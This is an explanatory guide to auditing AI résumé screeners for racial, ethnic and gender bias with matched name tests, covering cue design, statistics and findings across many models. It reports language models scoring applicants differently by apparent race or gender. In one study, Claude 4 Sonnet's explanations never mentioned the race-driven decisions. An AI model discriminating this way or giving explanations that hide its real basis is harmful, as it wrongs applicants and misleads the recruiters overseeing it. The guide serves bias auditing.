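Readers may infer social class from a name even when a résumé states the applicant's education. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) told respondents that a named person had a high school diploma, a degree from a state university or a degree from an Ivy League university. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower social class, though the difference was much smaller for Ivy League graduates. They had to think about class because the question asked about it, whereas a busy recruiter may never consider it.

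Names also suggest nationality. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues found that respondents were about 20 percentage points less likely to think someone was a US citizen if the person had a Hispanic name rather than a white name. Respondents were more likely to think someone with an Asian surname was a citizen if the first name was English. In Oreopoulos's Canadian experiment, however, an English first name did not help applicants with Chinese surnames. A name can change what readers infer about an applicant without changing their decision. To rule out guesses about visas, an auditor can include a line on every résumé stating that the applicant is allowed to work.

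Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics and found wide variation even among names of the same race and gender. The results of a test that compares one Emily with one Lakisha may therefore apply only to those two names. Using many names per group solves that problem, but the average Black name would still suggest a lower social class than the average white one, so the auditor also has to choose names with similar ratings for income and education.

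Americans' ratings of names are of little use in Britain or India. *Beware of names* (2026) reports a survey of 900 people in Italy, Germany and the United States, who rated about 120 first names and 120 surnames in each country. Their perceptions of the names' gender and social status varied substantially, and a single name often conveyed several attributes. In India, a surname that reveals caste to a recruiter from one state may not reveal it to a recruiter from another.

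### Other cues on the page

Keita and colleagues used several cues together. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. Besides a name, each version had an honorific, pronouns, a few words describing the applicant's character, and a clause about affiliations and languages.

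Honorifics make gender clear when a name doesn't. American readers may not know whether Jia is a man or a woman, a problem Goh investigated in *Are Brenda, Juanita, and Latoya More Feminine Than Jia and Neha?* But "Mrs." also reveals that a woman is or has been married, while "Mr." doesn't reveal a man's marital status.

Memberships make ethnicity clear but often add other information about the applicant. In the résumés by Keita and colleagues, Black applicants belonged to the National Society of Black Engineers or a local Black professional group, and volunteered in science and technology programs. White applicants belonged to a university alumni network and mentored locally. Arab applicants spoke Arabic and had worked or studied in the Middle East or North Africa. An employer could value some of these activities for reasons unrelated to ethnicity, and Keita and colleagues accept that they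 can't separate the effect of an applicant's group from the effect of the text used to signal it. The résumés would match more closely if every applicant had the same role, such as treasurer, in a Nigerian, Polish or neighborhood association.

Religious volunteering allows a similar comparison. The accountant from Lagos could keep the books for a mosque, a church or a food bank, with the same duties and hours in each version. Comparing the two religious versions with the food bank version shows whether the tool reacts to religion in general or to one religion in particular. Yoruba families include both Muslims and Christians, so her name and birthplace can stay the same, which separates the effect of religion from that of origin.

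Dialect is more likely to appear in a cover letter or interview answer than in a list of jobs. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. A text rewritten in dialect may also seem less formal, so an auditor should include a version in informal standard English. Résumé format can affect the result before a model evaluates anything. If a parser built for American résumés misreads the dates on a German one, the applicant appears to have less experience, so the auditor should compare the parsed fields before the scores.

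Real applicants sometimes remove these cues. In *Whitened Résumés*, Kang, DeCelles and colleagues (2016) studied Black and Asian job-seekers who changed a first name or left out an ethnic organization to avoid discrimination. They also applied for 1,600 entry-level jobs using made-up résumés with and without such cues, Quartz reports. Black applicants got callbacks about 10% of the time with the cues left in and 25% with them removed. For Asian applicants, the rates were about 12% and 21%. Employers that advertised a commitment to diversity discriminated no less, but applicants were less likely to hide their race from them, according to an article from the University of Toronto. The people who most expect discrimination may therefore send résumés quite unlike a test résumé full of ethnic cues.

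### Checking that the screener recognizes the cue

People's ratings of a name don't show how a language model interprets it. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models with 40 name pairs from Elder and Hayes's database. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether the models recognized the names, and that a small gap could therefore reflect a weak cue.

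Keita and colleagues drew 504 of their résumés at random, 84 from each ethnic group, and asked four models to guess each applicant's gender and ethnicity. The models could answer "cannot tell", which counted as a failure to recognize the group. They gave each model every applicant twice, once with the full profile and once with only the honorific and name.

| Intended group | Recognized from full profile | "Cannot tell" from full profile | Recognized from name only |
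|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | 100.0% | 0.0% | 93.5% |
| Hispanic | 99.7% | 0.3% | 83.9% |
| Asian | 99.1% | 0.6% | 81.2% |
| Black | 98.5% | 0.6% | 45.8% |
| Native American | 48.2% | 46.4% | 42.3% |
| White | 7.7% | 86.9% | 30.4% |

The full profiles worked well for four groups, but names alone, which are the only cue in most name tests, would have made a weak test for Black applicants. One reason may be that many of them had surnames, such as Johnson, that were also on the white list.

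The Native American cues were weak rather than misleading. When the models did name a group for these applicants, they were right 90% of the time.

The result for white applicants affects every comparison with them. An alumni network and some mentoring don't indicate any ethnicity, so the models were comparing, for example, an openly Arab applicant with one whose background was unstated. A model that reacted to any mention of ethnicity would then appear to react specifically to Arabs. Adding white applicants with an explicit background, such as members of a Polish cultural society, would help separate these two reactions. The same problem complicates the salary results, because the two groups the models often failed to recognize tended to get the lowest estimates.

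This check does not show whether a applicant's ethnicity affects a model's scores. A model may answer "cannot tell" because post-training, the later stage of training that shapes its behavior, has made it reluctant to guess anyone's race, but the name could still affect its scores. Another model may identify every Arab applicant when asked but not use ethnicity when it scores them. Keita and colleagues also asked only about gender and ethnicity, so they would have missed any inferences the models made about class or immigration status. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and an auditor would need to repeat the check on whichever model the screening tool uses.

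### When a cue is relevant to the job

Auditors look for cues that are irrelevant to the job, since a screener has no legitimate reason to react to them, but which cues are irrelevant depends on the job. Suppose an applicant for a sales job lists fluent Mandarin. If the company has or wants customers in China or Taiwan, a higher score is reasonable. For a job packing boxes in a warehouse, Mandarin looks irrelevant, and a change in score suggests that the tool is reacting to the applicant's presumed origin.

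Other explanations are still possible. The warehouse team may speak Mandarin, or the tool may treat a second language as a sign that the applicant is overqualified and will soon leave. An embedding score can also fall because the extra line makes the résumé less similar to the job description. Replacing Mandarin with French would show how the tool reacts to another language that the job doesn't require.

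For the sales job, the auditor can list the same Mandarin skills on résumés for Emily Clark and Wei Li. Suppose listing Mandarin adds five points to Emily's score and only one to Wei's. This difference doesn't prove bias, because the tool may have already given Wei credit for Mandarin based on his name. It is fairer to compare their final scores once both résumés state the same level of fluency. If Wei's score is still lower, the tool is penalizing him for his name or for something it infers from the name.

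A modest self-description is harder to classify because norms about self-praise vary between cultures, but modest wording can also claim less responsibility. An employer may reasonably give less credit for "helped prepare the accounts" than for "led the preparation of the accounts". To test style alone, the auditor has to keep the facts fixed. For example, both versions of an application could state that the applicant prepared accounts for six subsidiaries, with only one adding that she is an outstanding accountant.

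A tool that prefers the boastful version rewards a claim the employer can't check, but it may do this for every applicant, whatever their name or background. In that case no applicant gets a lower score for belonging to a group, and the tool harms a group only if its members tend to write more modestly. An auditor would need real applications to show that they do, because the auditor decides how modest the invented applicants are.

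### What "the same qualifications" means across countries

An auditor who puts two different names on the same résumé keeps the qualifications equal. If one version lists a degree from Lagos and the other a degree from Leeds, the qualifications may no longer be equal.

Grades and degree lengths aren't directly comparable across countries. A 1.3 is an excellent grade in Germany but a poor grade point average in the United States. A bachelor's degree usually takes three years in England and four in the United States. Agencies such as UK ENIC can establish that a foreign degree is at the same level as a domestic one. But two accountants with such degrees may have studied different tax laws, and a recruiter in Manchester will probably know more about the reputation of the University of Leeds than that of the University of Lagos.

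If a tool gives the Lagos degree a lower score, the auditor needs to know what the job requires. The lower score is defensible if the job involves British tax law and nothing on the résumé shows that the applicant has learned it. It is much harder to defend if she lists a British tax qualification and an official statement that her degree is comparable, because the most likely remaining reason is that the tool treats an unfamiliar university as a worse one. Unfamiliar employers raise the same problem, which a short description of the company's size and business can reduce.

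Varying the name and the degree separately helps to show what the tool is reacting to. Suppose it gives these scores to four otherwise identical applicants:

| | Leeds degree | Lagos degree |
|---|---|---|
| English name | 80 | 75 |
| Nigerian name | 78 | 70 |

The Lagos degree lowers the score by 5 points for the applicant with an English name and by 8 for the applicant with a Nigerian name. A real difference in the quality of the degrees might justify the 5-point penalty, but it can't explain why the penalty is larger for the applicant with a Nigerian name. This comparison calls for some caution because an English name with a Lagos degree is an unusual combination. For instance, the tool may add points for having studied abroad, which would shrink the 5-point penalty.

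### Whether race can change while all else stays fixed

Better names and closer matching bring a test nearer to an ideal in which only race changes. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that this ideal is mistaken. The title refers to a comedy sketch in which Murphy goes around New York made up as a white man. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that makeup and invented résumés can change the signs of race, but she objects to treating those signs as race itself.

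Kohler-Hausmann argues that if race is a social category rather than a biological one, it consists of more than the features by which people recognize it. A name like Lakisha affects an employer because of the history, institutions and expectations attached to being Black in America. Without them the name would be an arbitrary sound, so changing the name also changes much of what the experimenter claims to have held fixed. She concludes that discrimination can't be defined as the causal effect of switching race, because calling a decision discriminatory is partly a judgment that it is wrong, and that judgment requires an account of what the racial category is and why acting on it is wrong.

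Names can signal class as well as race, so an auditor who doesn't match names on perceived class may attribute class prejudice to race. But if employers assume that Black applicants are lower class, matching may remove part of the discrimination that the test is supposed to measure. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues think either choice can be right, depending on the study's purpose. They point out that matching on class works only if perceptions of race don't themselves cause perceptions of class.

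In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow had already proposed a way to keep such experiments meaningful. They treat race as made up of many elements, including skin color, dialect, religion, neighborhood and class. Nobody can assign a person a different race, but a researcher can change some of these elements one at a time, or change only what an employer sees. In a correspondence study, the employer receives the treatment. Whatever race turns out to be, the Boston and Chicago experiment supports the claim that putting a Black-sounding name on a résumé instead of a white-sounding one lowered the callback rate.

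This reply works well for measurement, and it gives auditors a good reason to report which cue they changed instead of claiming to have isolated race or culture. But it doesn't establish which cues belong in the bundle or when an employer may use them. Most people would object if the accountant from Lagos lost an interview because she sang in a Nigerian church choir, but not if she lost it because she lacked a required tax certificate. A test can measure both effects in the same way, but explaining why the first is discrimination and the second may not be requires an argument like the one Kohler-Hausmann asks for.

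## Running a matched-application test on an AI screener

An auditor can test an AI screener with the same kind of matched applications that economists send to human employers. If only the applicant's name changes, the experiment is a name test. The procedure is:

1. Choose the tool and fix its settings.
2. Collect job postings.
3. Write base résumés that could score higher or lower.
4. Insert the cues.
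5. Choose the decision format.
6. Randomize the order of applicants and requests.
7. Run the test, repeating some requests.
8. Calculate the gap and its uncertainty.
9. Check that the test could have found a gap, and that an irrelevant change doesn't produce one.

### What changes when the subject is a machine

An auditor can send a language model the same résumé under two names and compare the results, because each request can start with no memory of the others. A human employer would probably notice the duplicate. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) sent 248,400 separate requests to models playing a venture capital investor, varying only the founder's name, pronouns and university.

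An auditor can also easily repeat runs. Suppose the accountant from Lagos gets a "yes" in 80 of 100 runs under an English name and in 50 of 100 under her own. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, even though the auditor has used only one résumé.

The drawback is that the model's answers depend on the prompt. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 produce four rewordings of their prompt by translating it into a foreign language and back. They also removed the interview transcripts, added an instruction to follow anti-discrimination guidance, and moved the job from a diverse Texas school district to a mostly white one in West Virginia. The general pattern of their results stayed the same under all these changes, but they tested the changes only on GPT-3.5.

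Heckman and Siegelman's objection about unequal variance carries over only in part. Neumark had to infer how widely recruiters' guesses about unseen qualities varied. A test of a single screener involves no such range of recruiters, and the auditor can often see its scores. But a similar problem arises if the screener gives one group less credit for good qualifications and penalizes it less for poor ones, as in this invented example:

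| Base résumé | Score with English name | Score with Nigerian name |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50 | 56 |
| Average | 65 | 65 |
| Strong | 80 | 74 |

Suppose an AI screener scores a weak résumé higher with a Nigerian name than with an English one, and scores a strong résumé lower with the Nigerian name by the same amount. The average gap across the two résumés is zero. But if the employer's cutoff is 55, the weak résumé passes only with the Nigerian name, and if the cutoff is 75, the strong résumé passes only with the English name. A test with résumés of one quality could therefore find bias in either direction or none. An auditor can vary the quality of the résumés, report the gap at each level and use the employer's actual cutoff.

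### Settings, postings and base résumés

The auditor should test the tool with the settings the employer uses, including temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Many auditors set the temperature to 0 to reduce random variation, because the model then picks the most probable word each time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against this because changing the temperature can change the result as well as the noise. Suppose a tool normally answers "yes" to 55% of requests with an English name and 45% with a Nigerian name. At temperature 0 it would always accept the first and reject the second, turning a 10-point gap into a 100-point one. If the normal rates were 95% and 85%, it would always accept both, and the gap would disappear.

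Some models can also reason in writing before they answer, and an employer may turn this off to save money. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on increasing amounts of harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training examples were harmful. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. The experiment did not involve hiring, but it suggests that a result with one reasoning setting may not apply to the other.

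An auditor working for an employer can use that employer's own vacancies as the test postings. Gao and colleagues wanted results comparable with the large American experiment by Kline and colleagues, so they sampled 6,007 entry-level US postings to match its mix of companies. But their prompt gave only the company, job title, location and date, so the models had no list of duties or requirements to compare the applicants with, as most real screening tools do.

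The base résumés need to leave room for a cue to help or hurt the applicant. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), most models shortlisted every applicant, so their yes-or-no decisions could not reveal a difference between groups. A pilot run without cues shows whether this is likely. If the screener accepts nearly everyone, the auditor needs weaker résumés or more demanding jobs. Borderline résumés make the test most sensitive, but they exaggerate how often a name would change the decision for a typical applicant.

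Yashwant and colleagues include both applicants who match the job and applicants who clearly don't. An auditor who tested only qualified applicants could miss a tool that promotes unqualified members of a favored group. It also helps to check that the screener can recognize a better applicant, because a tool that chose at random would have no ethnic gap on average but would be no use to an employer. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tests this ability with pairs in which one applicant is demonstrably more qualified, and counts how often the screener picks that person.

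### Inserting the cues

Gaebler and colleagues started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs, each with a résumé and a transcript of a recorded interview. They changed names, titles and pronouns to make eight versions of each application, one for a man and one for a woman from each of four racial groups. They also removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a reference to a husband, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random.

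Software can then confirm that nothing else has changed. Keita and colleagues used an automatic check that rejected any difference between versions of a résumé other than the inserted cues.

This is harder if a language model writes the versions, because it may also reword the applicant's experience. Yashwant and colleagues propose checking for this by measuring how much each version's similarity to the job description differs from the original's. But their audit uses the same similarity score to measure bias, so a lower score could mean either that the rewriting weakened the qualifications or that the tool penalizes the cue. Comparing the texts directly would be safer. They also recommend that, when a language model does the scoring, a model from a different family should write the résumés, since a model may give higher scores to text in its own style.

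### Choosing a decision format

Vohra and Ravikiran tested the same résumés in three formats, asking for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision on an interview, and a ranking of four applicants.

| Format | What the auditor compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Average scores | A small difference may never affect who gets an interview |
| Yes or no | Success rates | Misses changes in score that don't cross the cutoff |
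| Ranking | Average positions | Depends on the other applicants and their order |

The auditor should usually record results in the format the employer's tool uses. If the tool scores each application and then applies a cutoff, the auditor should record both the score and the decision.

Testing how a screener ranks applicants requires a more elaborate design. Four copies of one résumé under four names look like a test, and the sensible answer is a tie. All five models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested gave that answer every time. These ties don't show anything about race in particular, because the models also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* treats such ties as correct and counts how often a screener declines to choose between equally qualified applicants.

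Vohra and Ravikiran also built lists of four résumés of different quality to find out how a name affects the ranking of unequal applicants. They rotated the names across lists, so that the strongest résumé had a Black name in one list and an Asian name in another, and each group appeared equally often at every quality level. No single list looked like a test, but averaging over all of them isolated the effect of the name.

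### Order, repeats and missing answers

Screeners may favor whoever comes first in a list, so each group should appear equally often in each position. The order of the requests matters too, because if the auditor sends all the applications with English names in the morning and all those with Nigerian names in the afternoon, an update to the model at noon could look like ethnic bias.

It is easy to assign names to résumés unevenly by mistake, as Vohra and Ravikiran did in part of their own study. When they reworded the instructions for some of the hiring tests, they seemed to find a penalty of 0.32 rating points for Black names. But their schedule for these tests had put Black names on weaker résumés, which averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the résumés with white names. The penalty disappeared when they reassigned the names evenly.

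Repeating each request reduces random variation, but only up to a point. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 100% across a test's questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times halves it. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. For the same reason, an auditor with a fixed budget often gains more from new base résumés than from further repeats. If the tool answers in one word and the provider reveals the probability of each word, the auditor can use the probability of "yes" directly and avoid the randomness of individual answers.

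Some answers will be unusable, and discarding them can bias the results. In Facchini's study, 251 answers did not follow the required format. In one model's run, these failures occurred mostly among founders with minority names and less prestigious universities. Facchini recovered all 251 decisions with a fixed rule, because excluding them would have made that model's investments look larger than they were. An auditor should write such rules before seeing the results and count the failures separately for each group.

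### The gap and McNemar's test

When a screener makes yes-or-no decisions, a matched pair is discordant if one version succeeds and the other fails. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles and asked whether each applicant should advance to a phone screen. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a white-sounding name and the other a Black-sounding name. Only the white-named version succeeded in 953 pairs (*b*), and only the Black-named version succeeded in 443 (*c*). The model made the same decision about both versions in the other 22,628 pairs.

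Pairs with matching decisions add equally to both groups' success rates, so the gap depends only on the discordant pairs and the total number of pairs, *n*:

gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test asks whether the discordant pairs favor one group more than chance would explain. If neither group had an advantage, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and about 698 of the 1,396 would favor each side. The test statistic measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

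χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Subtracting 1 corrects slightly for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. The statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance only about 5% of the time. A value of 186 is equivalent to getting 953 heads in 1,396 tosses of a fair coin, which is practically impossible.

GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of all applicants. It rejected roughly 8% of those with white names and 10% of those with Black names. This 2-percentage-point gap is small relative to the acceptance rate, but it means that applicants with Black names were rejected about a quarter more often.

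McNemar's test can also miss differences that favor each group about equally often. Another model in the same audit made different decisions in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, but the differences split almost evenly between the groups (1,382 to 1,421). The gap was not statistically significant, even though the two names received different decisions in more than one pair in nine. An auditor should report the number of discordant pairs as well as the gap.

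### Repeated postings and many comparisons

The coin-toss calculation treats every pair as independent, but Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each posting. If something about a company or job title makes the model treat Black names worse, all four pairs may show the effect, and they would then give less information than four pairs from different postings. In the extreme case where all four always gave the same result, the true standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the gap, would be twice the simple estimate.

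Clustered standard errors correct for this by measuring how similar the results within each posting are. Another method is to repeatedly draw whole postings at random, with replacement, and recalculate the gap each time. Gao and colleagues did this 2,000 times and got a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for GPT-3.5-turbo. Treating all the pairs as independent gives the same interval to two decimal places, so the clustering hardly mattered here. It isn't safe to assume this in advance, because Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the simple one on a reading test where many questions shared a passage.

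Applications and names can repeat, as postings do. Gaebler and colleagues clustered their standard errors by original application because all eight versions of each one shared its strengths and weaknesses. Thousands of résumés may also share the same five Nigerian names.

Testing many models or groups increases the chance of a false positive. At the usual 5% threshold, an auditor who tests 14 unbiased models has about a 51% chance of finding at least one significant gap, if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 14 = 0.0036. Two of the models in Gao and colleagues' audit had gaps that were significant at the 5% threshold but not at the corrected one.

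The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the results the auditor reports as significant. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, compares the *k*-th one with a threshold of 0.05 × *k* / *m*, and counts every result up to the last one at or below its threshold as significant. With four p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the first three results are significant. Bonferroni would accept only the first. Either correction has to include every comparison the auditor ran. The statistical software described in *evalci* (2026) applies the correction to all comparisons automatically, so that users can't correct only for the ones they choose to report.

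### Making a null result informative

If a test finds no significant gap, the tool may be fair, or the test may have been too small or badly designed to detect bias. Kaplan compares measuring a model's behavior to using a laboratory scale, which needs to read zero when nothing has changed, give the right reading for known weights, and have a stated precision. Four checks serve similar purposes in a hiring audit.

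The **minimum detectable effect** is the smallest gap that the test would probably find. A common standard is 2.8 standard errors, which gives an 80% chance of a significant result. Suppose an auditor runs 2,000 pairs and 6% of them are discordant. The standard error is about √120 / 2,000, or 0.55 points, so the minimum detectable effect is about 1.5 points. The test could easily miss a 1-point gap, which would take about 4,700 pairs to detect reliably.

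Before running the test, the auditor sets an **equivalence margin**, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, for example 1 point in either direction. The test supports equal treatment only if the whole 90% interval for the gap lies inside that margin. If the measured gap is 0.2 points, 2,000 pairs give an interval of about −0.7 to 1.1, which is inconclusive. With 8,000 pairs, the interval is −0.25 to 0.65, and the auditor can rule out a gap of 1 point.

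Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from effects that an earlier study had found in charitable aid. This is a sensible way to test whether those effects also occur in hiring, but it doesn't establish that smaller effects are harmless. An employer with 200,000 applicants might reasonably care about a gap of half a point, since it could affect hundreds of people.

**Planted disparity.** The auditor adds a known bias to a copy of the results and checks that the analysis finds it. For example, they could change 60 of the Nigerian-named applicants' successes to rejections in the 2,000-pair test. The measured gap should rise from 0.2 to 3.2 points. If it doesn't, the analysis contains an error. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of four sizes in their medical triage rankings. Their analysis measured a disparity of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, but its estimates for the two smallest,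 0.05 and 0.10, were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Editing the results to add a known bias tests only the analysis. To test the whole procedure, the auditor could instruct a copy of the screener to deduct points from applicants with Nigerian names. If the audit doesn't detect this bias, the names may be too weak a cue for the screener to recognize.

In a **placebo contrast**, the auditor makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one English name with another. Suppose that replacing English names with Nigerian ones changes 6% of decisions, while replacing them with other English names changes 5%. Most of the changed decisions then probably have nothing to do with ethnicity. But if the switch to Nigerian names mostly hurts applicants, while the switch to other English names helps as often as it hurts, that difference is still evidence of bias.

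Placebos are particularly useful because screeners can be sensitive to trivial edits. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), even the models best at identifying strong applicants reversed a large fraction of their decisions when résumés were reworded to describe the same skills.

### What an audit report should disclose

An audit report should state the exact version of the model and the date of the test, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. In September 2025 Facchini tested models from four providers but did not record which version answered each request, and later had to rely on the original code to establish what had been tested. A year after the test, only one of the models was still available in the same way under the same name. With identical prompts, its preference for founders from elite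 universities was about four-fifths as large as before. An employer should therefore repeat the audit when its provider changes the model.

The hardware and number format used to run a model can also change an audit's result. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) had a language model predict from census records whether people were employed. Running it in a less precise number format, which many companies use to save money, raised the share of people it selected from 45% to 54%. The gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, which turned a fail into a pass under a 5-point limit. Every pass-or-fail result that changed in the study was close enough to the limit that sampling error could also have changed it, so a report that gives the gap and its uncertainty interval is more informative than one that gives only a verdict.

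Another auditor would also need the following to check or repeat the test:

- the full prompt, temperature, reasoning setting, decision format and cutoff
- where the postings and base résumés came from, and how often the résumés succeeded without cues
- every name or other cue, with evidence that the screener recognized it
- the number of pairs, postings, base résumés and names
- the number of pairs with each of the four outcomes, and the number of unusable answers in each group
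- the minimum detectable effect, the equivalence margin, and the results of the planted disparities and placebos
- every comparison the auditor ran, including which ones they planned before seeing any results

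## What name tests on language models have found

Most name tests on language models have used American names to compare Black applicants with white ones, or women with men. Their results conflict. Several early tests found that models favored white applicants. More recent tests have often found a small advantage for Black applicants and for women, but one of the newest found that models estimated higher salaries for men.

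### The first tests

In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models by putting different names on the same résumés and measuring which versions best matched a job description. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes this as a simulation of the stage where a tool narrows a large pool of applicants to a few. White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85% of the comparisons, and female-associated names in only 11%.

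Haozhe An and colleagues (2024) had language models write emails telling applicants whether they had got a job. The models accepted white applicants more often than Hispanic ones, but acceptance rates varied across the 820 prompt templates. Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, asked GPT-3.5 to score and write résumés. The résumés it wrote for women listed less experience, and those for Asian and Hispanic names included signs of immigration, such as a foreign education. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), however, found a bias against men in résumé scores.

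### Ratings of teachers and of random résumés

Gaebler and colleagues had models rate the matched versions of their 801 teaching applications for suitability. The models slightly favored women and applicants who weren't white. The researchers also tried the impact ratio, a common auditing measure that divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. The ratios showed some disparities but were too imprecise to support strong conclusions, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models*. Comparing matched versions of the same application is more precise because differences in qualifications don't add noise.

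An, Huang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied emails, created about 361,000 résumés for *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*. They gave the résumés names that signaled gender and race, and assigned work experience, education and skills at random, so no group had better qualifications on average. Five models scored the résumés from 0 to 100: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3-70b.

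The scores were higher for women and lower for Black men. The researchers call this pattern consistent in their VoxDev summary, *AI in hiring*. An audit that compared all Black applicants with all white ones could have missed it, because higher scores for Black women would offset lower scores for Black men. The differences were small, about 1–2% by one later account.

### Adding the employer to the prompt

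In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) suspected that earlier tests were too simple. They started from two existing test designs, one of which used real résumés from people in information technology. Every prompt used one of four wordings to tell the model not to discriminate. In this simple setting, the gaps between Black and white applicants were close to zero.

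Karvonen and Marks then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11 in favor of Black applicants, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest average gap in any setting was about 12 points, though the gap reached 15 for some combinations of model, context and anti-bias wording. Whenever gaps appeared, they favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

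Asking the models to write out their reasoning before deciding removed the racial gap in the Meta setting, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only applicants in the top 10%. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the applicant's apparent race or gender. Its explanations never mentioned race or gender, so a recruiter could not have noticed the bias by reading them.

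Meta's careers page includes phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have led the models to favor minority applicants. Karvonen and Marks removed all such phrases, and the gaps stayed about the same size. But they kept the warning against bias in every prompt, so their main results can't show whether company details produce a gap without it.

They also replaced applicants' names with membership in a college's alumni network. Models favored applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. This could reflect the colleges' reputations rather than race. A further experiment, in which they edited the models' internal calculations, helps distinguish between these explanations.

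As a language model reads, each of its layers represents the text as a list of numbers, *v*. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists over texts that signaled Black people and over texts that signaled white people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction for race, *u*, with a length of 1. They then moved every list to the midpoint between the groups along that direction, *b*:

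v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

For example, if texts about white people averaged 2 along this direction and texts about Black people averaged 4, the edit would set every text to 3 and leave the rest of the list unchanged. The researchers made a similar edit for gender. In the four open models they edited, gaps usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

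The edit also shrank the advantage for applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse, even though the researchers had derived the race direction from texts unrelated to these colleges. This is good evidence that the models were reacting at least partly to race.

### Fourteen models on one test

Gao and colleagues gave the same yes-or-no phone-screen task to fourteen models released over three years. Their results are shown below in percentage points. A positive gap means the model favored white or male names, and a negative gap means it favored Black or female names. Gaps in parentheses are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

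| Model | Release date given | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2024 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
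| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | November 2025 | −0.40 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

The date given for Claude Haiku 4.5 is a year before its release, so either the date or the model's name is wrong. Either way, no model after GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favored white or male names.

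Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across generations of models. The evidence that newer models rarely favor white applicants on this task is strong, since it covers thirteen models from eight developers. The evidence about older models is much weaker, because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023. It was also unusually lenient, accepting 91% of applicants while the others accepted 13% to 78% in the race test.

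Gao and colleagues also suggest that models have become more neutral as post-training has improved. OpenAI's models fit that pattern, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the test, has the second-largest gap in favor of Black names.

They also report that race and gender gaps rise and fall together across models, which might indicate a common cause in post-training. This result, too, depends on including GPT-3.5-turbo. The correlation between the race and gender gaps is about 0.3 with that model and roughly zero without it.

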